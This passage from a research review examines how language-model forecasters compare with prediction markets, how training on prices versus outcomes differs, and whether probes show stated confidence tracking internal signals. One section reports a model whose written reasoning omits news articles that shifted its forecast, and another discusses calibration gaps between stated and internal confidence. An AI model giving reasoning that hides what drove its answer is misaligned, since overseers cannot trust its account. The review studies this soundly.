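On the full set of 1,367 events, GPT-5's Brier score was 0.184 and the market's was 0.187, each with a margin of error of 0.006. GPT-5 was better calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.042 compared with 0.069 for the market. It may have done more than copy the market's prices and move them towards 50%, but these scores don't show that it did. Betting on its forecasts returned about 94 cents for each dollar staked.

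A model that is shown the market price can also forecast less accurately than the price itself. ForecastBench, a benchmark that draws half its questions from forecasting platforms, runs its own baseline models with and without the market price in the prompt. It scores them on an index where higher is better and a constant forecast of 50% scores 50. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that these models had a median score of 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. They would have scored about 70.9 if they had submitted the price they saw.

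In other fields, the consensus may be a poor guide. *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026), a study of company earnings forecasts, found that showing models the analysts' consensus brought more of the models' forecasts within the analysts' range but increased their average error against reported earnings.

Outcome training doesn't seem to stop models from following a visible market price. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (*Do Your Own Research*, 2026) trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions with a Brier reward. During training, the model searched for its own evidence but couldn't see the market price. When the team later showed the price, the trained model, its untrained version and four leading commercial models all converged on the crowd's forecasts. Their Brier scores ranged from 0.186 to 0.215, and the crowd's was 0.189. A test with visible prices is therefore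 a poor measure of what a model could work out for itself.

### Prices and outcomes as training targets

Developers can also train a model to match market prices, which teaches it the consensus. In the earlier drug-trial example, a reward based on the market price of 80% would favor answering 80%, whereas a reward based on outcomes would favor the model's better estimate of 40%.

The two targets often teach the same thing, however. Let $I$ be the model's information, let $J$ be the traders' information, and let $m$ be the price. A model that can't see the price and trains on it learns to give the average price for cases that look the same to it, $\mathbb{E}[m\mid I]$. If the price is the right probability given $J$, and $J$ includes everything in $I$, then

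$$\mathbb{E}[m\mid I]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[P(Y=1\mid J)\,\big|\,I\bigr]=P(Y=1\mid I),$$

which is also the best forecast under outcome training. The targets come apart only if the market is wrong about what its own information implies or lacks something the model knows. This makes them a natural comparison. Where a price-trained copy and an outcome-trained copy of one model disagree, the outcomes would show whether the second copy had learned something beyond the consensus.

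Prices are available before events resolve and are much less noisy than single outcomes, but Xu et al. warn that they can contain errors from thin trading, herding and traders' own mistakes. The football win rates in the earlier experiment also reduced noise, but they came from past results rather than opinions.

Levy tried both targets, starting with a simulation that used maths problems with answers between 25 and 75. One version of the model trained on the exact answers and another on coin flips, so that a problem with the answer 40 gave a target of 100 with a 40% chance and 0 otherwise. After 512 examples, the model got about 75% of answers right with exact targets and 65% with coin flips. Rewarding only the correct format gave 67.5%, so the coin-flip targets were, if anything, worse than no information about the answers.

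Levy then trained small Qwen2.5 models on the prices of Polymarket's 512 most heavily traded questions, together with short news summaries. The average cross-entropy between the 1.5-billion-parameter model's forecasts and the prices fell from 1.66 to 0.42, compared with 0.62 for the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But forecasts that exactly match the prices get the best possible score on this measure, so it can't show whether a model's forecasts contain information that the prices don't reflect.

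Training on outcomes failed, and the models ended up answering 50% to every question. In a note added in October 2026, Levy points out that these experiments divided rewards by their standard deviation, and says this weakens the outcome results. That flaw usually pushes forecasts towards 0% and 100%, so it doesn't obviously explain a collapse to 50%. The outcome experiments also used different questions and a Wikipedia tool instead of news summaries, so they don't give a fair comparison of the two targets.

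A 2026 attempt to switch from Polymarket prices to real outcomes went better. It used the far larger DeepSeek V3.1, which could search old web pages and data during training, and the model's Brier score improved substantially. But the test had only 100 Metaculus questions, and a Brier score on so few questions typically has a standard error of 0.02 to 0.03. The model, its tools and its training questions changed along with the target.

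Training on prices brought quick gains on heavily traded questions, but the gains carried over poorly to other questions. This may be because popular questions attract a lot of published commentary, so a model can learn to find a good forecast online instead of working one out. If so, training on prices would encourage imitation even when the developer hides the prices from the model. A clean test would train two copies of one model on the same questions and evidence, one on prices and the other on outcomes, but none of these experiments did this.

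### Models against crowds and markets in 2026

Recent models come close to human crowds on some tests, but outcome-trained models still do worse than market prices in published comparisons. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Experiment | Forecaster | Training for forecasting | Questions | Model | Market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues | 14-billion-parameter model, seven forecasts combined | Outcomes | 1,265 | 0.190 | 0.151 |
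| Afifi and colleagues | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, price hidden | Outcomes | 265 | 0.254 | 0.189 |
| Afifi and colleagues | Same model, market price between 30% and 70% | Outcomes | 104 | 0.274 | 0.232 |
| Chai and colleagues | DeepForecaster-PPO | Quality of research and reasoning | 126 | 0.147 | 0.134 |

Afifi and colleagues emphasize that their model beat every commercial model they tested, including Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 0.256. But a constant forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25, slightly better than both models. Training did reduce the model's ECE from 0.185 to 0.128, but here too, better calibration alone is weak evidence of independent knowledge.

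The last row comes from *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026), which used Polymarket questions that resolved around the start of September 2026. A second model, without access to the outcomes, graded how well the forecasting model searched, weighed evidence and updated its forecasts. The forecasting model came closer to the market than GPT-5.5, which scored 0.205, but it was trained on these grades rather than on outcomes, so the result isn't evidence about outcome training.

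Newer information explains part of the markets' lead, but probably not all of it. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models for forecasts without letting them search, then compared each model's forecasts with market prices on the date of its training cutoff. The models were still substantially less accurate than the markets.

The gap between bots and expert human forecasters was smaller in 2026 than in 2025. In its spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus compared a team of the best bots with ten professional forecasters on 99 questions and hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. The bot team's head-to-head score was −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), where zero means equal performance, up from −20.03 in the previous comparison in 2025. The two teams' forecasts differed. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger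 margins. Individually, nine of the ten professionals outscored every bot.

The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) that a system from Cassi AI ranked above the median superforecaster on market questions, the first named system to do so. The institute says the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts all date from 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasting services, but the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges the same limitation and planned a new round of human forecasts for fall 2026.

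Both the superforecasters and the AI systems had a market price to start from. When Dominus compared 527 ForecastBench entries with the market, 442 were significantly worse, and none was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest to beating the market. The comparison puts the entries at a slight disadvantage because it uses the market price on the day forecasts were due, which is ten days newer than the price in the prompt. Against the older price, 69 of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard scored better than they would have by copying it, though some of these were probably lucky.

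### Questions where the model and the market disagree

*TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) is the only one of these studies that reports how accurate a model was specifically when it strongly disagreed with the market, and the study did not train that model. It tested ten models on 150 Kalshi markets at five points between each market's opening and close. The models could search the web but didn't receive the market price. Claude Opus 4.5 differed from the price by more than 20 percentage points in 303 forecasts.

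The table shows how often Claude's forecast was closer to the outcome in three price ranges. The last column shows how often this would happen if the market prices were the true probabilities.

| Market price | Strong disagreements | Claude closer | Expected if prices were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 points of 50% | 68 | 80.9% | 40–60% |
| 10 to 20 points from 50% | 52 | 65.4% | 30–70% |
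| More than 40 points from 50% | 81 | 19.8% | Under 10% |

When the market price was close to even and Claude's forecast differed from it, Claude's Brier score was 48% lower than the market's. Dominus also found that forecasters on ForecastBench did best relative to the market when the price was near 50%.

Claude's disagreements with the market in the bottom row may have been partly justified, even though they made its forecasts less accurate. If the market gives an event 95%, a forecast that differs by more than 20 points must be below 75%, and it can be closer than the market's only if the event doesn't happen. Such upsets occurred at least about twice as often as the prices implied. Claude may therefore have noticed real reasons for doubt that the market had missed but given them too much weight, since its Brier score on these forecasts was 72% higher than the market's. A weighted average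 of the two forecasts might have been more accurate than either.

These numbers are less certain than they look because several forecasts can come from the same market and share its outcome. The 16 or so upsets in the bottom row may therefore represent only a handful of events. The study gives no confidence intervals. Claude also did best just after markets opened, when few people had traded, and fell far behind near the close. Some of its success against early prices may have come from finding polls, betting odds or expert opinion online, in which case it was imitating a better-informed consensus.

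*AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a more practical test that combines a model-based system's forecasts with the market price. On a set of heavily traded markets, the system did worse than the price alone, but its forecasts still added useful information. On ForecastBench's market questions, where the system beat the market, adding the price didn't help. These results are evidence that language models can provide information that market prices don't reflect, but they don't show that outcome training helps them provide more of it.

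The closest evidence for an outcome-trained model is a trading simulation by Turtel and colleagues, in which their model's bets on Polymarket returned 10% overall and 20% on questions where the market was less confident. A model that only copied prices would have no profitable bets to make, so the returns suggest that some of the trained model's disagreements with the market were informative, even though the market had the better overall score. The total profit was only $52, and the simulation doesn't show whether the model could have made the same bets before training. To find out, researchers could run the *TimeSeek* breakdown on one model before and after outcome training, with prices hidden both times.

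## Whether stated probabilities follow what the model represents internally

A model could beat the market by making its own estimate or by repeating a better-informed source, and we can't tell which it did from its forecast scores. Some researchers therefore study the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token.

### What a probe can show

A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from a model's activations. To train one for correctness, researchers have the model answer thousands of questions, record its activations and mark each answer right or wrong. They leave the model itself unchanged. In the simplest version, the probe multiplies the activations $h$ by weights $w$, adds a constant $b$ and turns the result into a probability with the logistic function:

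$$p = \sigma(w\cdot h + b).$$

Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to minimize the average log score. The derivative of this average with respect to $b$ is the average of $p_i - y_i$, where $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This derivative is zero at the minimum, so the probe's average confidence on its training data equals the model's accuracy on that data.

A probe therefore has an advantage in calibration, because fitting it corrects its average confidence, while the model's stated probability gets no such correction. A lower expected calibration error (ECE) for the probe is thus weak evidence that the model represents the right probability internally. AUROC is a fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on $b$.

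A probe's high AUROC shows that the activations contain information about which answers are right, but the model may not use that information. Suppose a model gets most geography questions right and most chemistry questions wrong. A probe that detects the topic will predict correctness quite well, even if the model never estimates its own chance of being right.

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues could predict both correctness and stated confidence from activations at many points in the text, including points where changing the activations had no effect on the confidence the model then stated. A probe can therefore detect information that the model doesn't use when stating its confidence, so a probe alone can't show that an internal estimate helps to cause a forecast.

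### Probes in a forecasting model

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) compared the stated confidence of Eternis-Forecaster 8B with probes of the model. The company Eternis trained the model from Qwen3-8B on the same questions as OpenForecaster. The researchers came from Eternis and the interpretability company Goodfire.

Across ten sampled responses to each of 302 test questions, the model's stated confidence was nearly calibrated below 50% but too high above it. Answers with a stated confidence of about 93% were right 70% of the time, and those at about 75% were right 44% of the time. The probe's estimates stayed close to the actual frequency of correct answers across the whole range.

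The team also fitted probes to two models from the GLM family, which they had not trained for forecasting.

| Model | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.758 | 0.756 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.669 | 0.768 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.691 | 0.783 |

The probes were better calibrated than stated confidence in all three models. In the GLM models, they also ranked right answers above wrong ones more often, but in the forecasting model the two ranked answers equally well.

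The forecasting model's probe may look slightly better than it is. Sarfati and colleagues trained probes of three designs on each of the model's 36 layers, at up to seven points in the response, and seem to have used the test questions to choose the best one. For the GLM models, they chose the best probe using separate questions.

### Whether training fixed the ranking but not the scale

These results suggest but do not establish that forecasting training taught the model to rank its answers as well as its internal signal allows, but not to assign them the right probabilities. If so, the error would be easy to correct by relabelling the probabilities.

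The comparison uses different models rather than one model before and after training. The GLM models have a different developer and pretraining, so their stated confidence might have ranked answers poorly for some other reason. A better comparison would fit the same probes to Qwen3-8B, the forecasting model's starting point.

The GLM-4.7-Flash result is also weak. The model often drafted its answer during its reasoning, where the probe could read it. In the 423 responses that had no such draft and included a usable stated confidence, the probe's advantage in AUROC was 0.055 (95% confidence interval −0.006 to 0.111). The advantage was clearer for GLM-4.5-Air, at 0.110 (0.069 to 0.149), after the team removed responses that gave a probability partway through the reasoning.

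It is also unclear which reward trained the forecasting model. Sarfati and colleagues say only that the training was based on verifiable rewards. Prompts in the question set give a score of $-(1-q)^2$ for a right answer and $-1-q^2$ for a wrong one, where $q$ is the stated confidence. This is the RLCR reward minus 1, which has the same optimum. But training may have used a different reward from the one in the prompts. If the actual reward counted only correctness, the model's good ranking can't be the result of training that scored its confidence.

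Stated confidence and the probe could make different mistakes and still have equal AUROCs, so they may not contain the same information. The AUROCs may also be equal only on questions like those in training. On questions from Al Jazeera news, the AUROC of stated confidence fell to 0.587, not far above chance.

A maths experiment in the same paper gives some evidence that training that scores stated confidence does not make it rank answers as well as a probe does. The team trained Qwen3-8B with DCPO, which rewards both correctness and calibrated confidence, and tested it on competition problems. The probe's AUROC was 0.929. The best alternative was token probability, at 0.865, so stated confidence scored no higher than that.

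In that experiment, the team also used a separate set of problems to relabel the stated confidences before comparing them with the probe. Stated confidence then had a slightly lower ECE (0.125) than the probe (0.143). A probe's calibration advantage can therefore disappear once stated confidence gets a similar correction.

On factual questions, a correction of this kind worked well only on questions similar to those it was fitted to. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) relabelled the confidence that Qwen3-14B stated on trivia questions. ECE on new trivia questions fell from 0.178 to 0.013, about the same as the probe's 0.015. On three other sets of factual questions, the relabelled confidence had an average ECE of 0.274, while the probe, which was also trained only on trivia, averaged about 0.056. The probe's advantage on those sets can't come just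 from training on data with the right average accuracy.

### Forecasts that form before the reasoning

A forecasting model's written reasoning seems to have little effect on its confidence. Sarfati and colleagues tested this on Eternis-Forecaster 32B, a larger model in the same family, by having it either answer immediately or reason first. Its average confidence on each question was nearly the same either way, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between the two conditions.

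On 67% of questions, the model's immediate answer matched its most common answer after reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. It usually made the model more committed to its leading answer, and it corrected only 4% of wrong immediate answers.

In the 8-billion-parameter model, probes that read only the prompt already had an AUROC of about 0.76. A probe could do this well by detecting whether the news articles in the prompt contain a likely answer, without estimating whether a particular event will happen. The model was right at least 86% of the time when the articles mentioned the correct answer, and no more than 33% of the time when they didn't.

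Xi and colleagues found a similar limit with factual questions. Their probe was good at distinguishing questions the model could answer from those it couldn't, but much worse at distinguishing right from wrong answers to the same question, with an AUROC of only 0.650 for Qwen3-14B. Choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score worked about as well as choosing the most common answer.

Written reasoning can also omit evidence that affected the forecast. For 354 questions, Sarfati and colleagues removed one news article at a time from the 8-billion-parameter model's prompt, giving 1,303 comparisons. The stated probability moved by more than 5 percentage points in 460 of them. In 107 of those (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it normally did between repeated responses to the same prompt.

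Some of those 107 cases may be noise, because each probability was an average of only three responses. If single responses typically vary by 10 points, the difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of about 8 points and would exceed 5 points more than half the time even if the article had no effect.

A probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 78.5% of the 107 cases. This agreement is too weak a basis for calling the probe a "lie detector", as Sarfati and colleagues do, because reasoning can omit an influence without any intention to deceive, and a chance difference between responses could move both numbers together. When the team added a misleading article instead, the model adopted the article's claims and cited it on 81.2% of questions, and adopted them without mentioning it on only 2.5%.

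### Where stated confidence is stored

Kumaran and colleagues traced how stated confidence arises, mainly in Gemma 3 27B answering trivia questions. They asked whether the model works out its confidence only when a prompt asks for it, or does so automatically while processing its answer and retrieves the result later.

Their evidence favors the second. The prompt had a line break after the answer and a colon just before the place where the model stated its confidence. The team made four kinds of change to the activations at these points:

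- **Steering.** They added the typical difference between high-confidence and low-confidence activations. Doing this at the line break raised the stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered it.
- **Restoring.** They replaced the answer with uninformative average activations, and confidence collapsed. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone brought back part of it.
- **Averaging.** They replaced the activations at the line break with an average over many questions, which partly disrupted the stated confidence.
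- **Swapping.** They moved activations at the line break from a low-confidence question to a high-confidence one. Stated confidence fell, though the question and answer stayed the same.

The same changes at the next token had almost no effect. Changes at the line break worked best in earlier layers than changes at the colon did, as one would expect if the model stores its confidence at the line break and retrieves it at the colon.

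The team then blocked the flow of information from other tokens to the colon. Blocking it from the question and answer changed the model's output in about 10% of cases, no more than blocking it from an irrelevant token did. Blocking it from the line break changed the output in up to 21% of cases, but only with a short prompt, probably because a longer one gives the information other routes. Kumaran and colleagues describe retrieval as the main route to stated confidence but not the only one.

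Stated confidence also reflects more than token probabilities. Six measures based on token probability together explained 10% of its variation, whereas activations at the line break explained 38%.

These experiments show that an internal state formed after the answer helps produce the stated probability, which satisfies the causal half of the definition of belief. They don't establish that this state estimates whether the answer is true.

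### Confidence as readiness to commit

A follow-up suggests that the stored state mostly reflects how committed the model is to its answer. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had eight models answer questions and state their confidence. Later, the models saw their answers again and decided whether to give them to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted these decisions better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 AUROC.

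A difference like this can arise even if confidence is perfectly calibrated. Suppose a calibrated model withholds every answer below 60% confidence. Its confidence perfectly predicts whether it answers, but can't perfectly predict whether the answer is correct, since one in five answers with 80% confidence is wrong.

Token probability predicted correctness better than stated confidence did in the four models that didn't reason first, so Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could account for. In those models, what remained still predicted whether the model would withhold an answer (median AUROC 0.64), but it predicted correctness only about as well as chance (median AUROC 0.49). The earlier study *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) also found that stated confidence helped predict when four models would withhold an answer,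 after controlling for token probability.

Kumaran then fitted two probes to activations from Gemma 4 31B, taken just after the model answered and before any mention of withholding answers. One probe predicted the model's later decision with an AUROC of about 0.94, while the other predicted correctness with an AUROC of only about 0.66. Part of this gap is inevitable because correctness depends on the world as well as the model. But Kumaran also found that the directions for the decision and for correctness were nearly unrelated, and that adding a direction derived from stated confidence changed the model's later decisions.

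These results count against treating the stated number as an estimate of how likely the answer is to be true. They don't count against the model having beliefs if, as dispositionalists hold, readiness to act on an answer is part of believing it. Training that scores a model's confidence should tie the stated number more closely to correctness, but Kumaran didn't compare models before and after such training.

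### What confidence training changes inside a model

Training could improve stated confidence by giving the model a better internal estimate or by teaching it to use its existing estimate better. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of both in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*. They trained Llama-3-8B on factual questions with a reward of $2q-q^2$ for a right answer and $-q^2$ for a wrong one, where $q$ is the stated confidence. This is equivalent to the RLCR reward.

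Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy barely changed, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The improvement did not come only from lower confidence overall. In a separate check, the team sampled repeated answers to each question and found that the correlation between stated confidence and the share of correct answers rose from 0.18 to 0.52.

Training hardly changed the model's internal representations by the team's main measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA). CKA compares how two models arrange the same examples relative to one another, and a value of 1 means the arrangements are identical. At the point where the model states its confidence, CKA between the original and trained models stayed close to 1 in every layer. The model's predictions changed most, per token, at the confidence number.

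A second experiment makes it less likely that the result arose only because the training was too weak to change much. The team trained another copy of the model to write a special marker whenever its reasoning became uncertain. Its weights changed by a similar amount, but the representations in its later layers became clearly different from those in the original model.

Guo and colleagues conclude that training on stated confidence sharpens a signal the model already had. This seems plausible, but a CKA near 1 can't rule out a small, important change. CKA depends mostly on the directions in which activations vary most, and confidence may account for little of that variation. In another analysis, they did find that the final layer's activations lined up more neatly from low to high confidence after training.

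Guo and colleagues also found that replacing activations at the confidence number had almost no effect, while replacing them at random points in the reasoning caused more disruption. This fits the idea that the model forms its confidence earlier and only expresses it at the end, though they call the evidence suggestive because they changed one token at a time.

If the conclusion is right, a model's calibration can improve greatly without the model forming a new internal estimate. It is unclear whether this holds for forecasting, where training on outcomes could also change the estimate itself by teaching the model to weigh news better. Sarfati and colleagues raise the possibility that such training could degrade the internal signal. In their maths experiment, the probe's AUROC was higher in the DCPO-trained model (0.929) than in the untrained one (0.894), but the two models gave different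 answers, so the figures aren't a clean measure of how the signal changed.

### Matching statements to internal signals

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, also tried to connect stated confidence directly to an internal signal. They first located two directions in the activations of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One predicted how often the model answered a question correctly, and the other predicted the confidence it stated.

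In Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine similarity between the two directions stayed below 0.04, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a similarity about this small. When the model had to state its confidence and solve the problem in a single response, the team calculated the directions differently and found that they pointed away from each other, with a similarity as low as −0.63.

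Miao and Ungar then used a probe to estimate the model's chance of solving each problem and shifted the activations along the confidence direction by the amount expected to make the stated confidence match that estimate. On maths problems, ECE fell from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral-7B, from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5-7B.

This shows that the confidence direction controls the stated number. But the calibration comes from the probe, which was trained on correctness labels, so the result doesn't show that the model's stated probabilities would match its internal estimate without the probe.

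Miao and Ungar also found that confidence directions from base models could raise or lower the stated confidence of the instruction-tuned versions. They suggest that instruction-tuned models are overconfident because they fail to express an internal signal, not because they have lost it. But this explanation requires the signal for accuracy to survive post-training, and the experiment tested only the direction that controls the stated number.

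Steering requires access to the model's activations at inference time. Xi and colleagues avoided this by training the model to state the probe's estimate. They sampled responses from a reasoning model, replaced each stated confidence with the probe's score, and fine-tuned the base version on the edited responses. For Qwen3-14B, average ECE on the three unfamiliar datasets fell from 0.542 to 0.113, and AUROC rose from 0.715 to 0.783. Fine-tuning on the same responses with their original stated confidences left ECE at 0.522.

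The probe's scores worked better as training targets than the model's measured accuracy on each question, even though measured accuracy was the better estimate of how often the model would be right. Training on measured accuracy gave an ECE of 0.227 on the unfamiliar datasets. Xi and colleagues suggest that a model can easily learn to state what its activations already contain, but has to memorize differences between questions that its activations don't reflect. In *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) first trained a small add-on to predict how often a model's sampled answers would agree, a third kind of target that needs no answer key. They then adjusted the add-on with 1,000 correctness labels and achieved about 98% of the performance of training on over 560,000 labels.

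A model's own signals can provide much of the information needed to estimate its reliability, and relatively few facts about the world can correct the scale of those estimates. But neither reveals a misconception that the model repeats in every sample.

### An estimate of truth or of opinion

None of these experiments separates a model's internal estimate of what is true from its estimate of what people believe is true. The two estimates match on most questions, so a correctness probe could rely on either.

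Suppose a model has one estimate of what is true and another of what most people believe, and the two agree on 950 of 1,000 questions. On the other 50, the estimate of truth is right 35 times and the estimate of opinion 15 times. A probe that reads the estimate of truth will then get 20 more questions right than one that reads the estimate of opinion, a difference of 2 percentage points. The difference could be smaller on trivia, where popular opinion is seldom wrong.

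The causal experiments leave the same ambiguity. Moving activations from one question to another changed Gemma's stated confidence, but this would happen whether the activations represented "this answer is probably true" or "most people would accept this answer".

The probes did badly on shared misconceptions, where what people widely accept differs from what is true. Xi and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B multiple-choice questions with the options in four different orders. When the model gave the same wrong answer in every order, its probe still gave an average confidence of 0.67, and the other measures of confidence ranged from 0.65 to 0.89. The model may represent these answers as true, or the probe may be detecting how widely people accept them.

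Forecasting questions could help separate these explanations, because events sometimes contradict the consensus. Researchers could fit one probe to outcomes and another to market prices, then change the activations along each probe's direction and see which change moves the forecast. The outcome probe would have to predict results that prices miss, because otherwise it might be a second measure of opinion.
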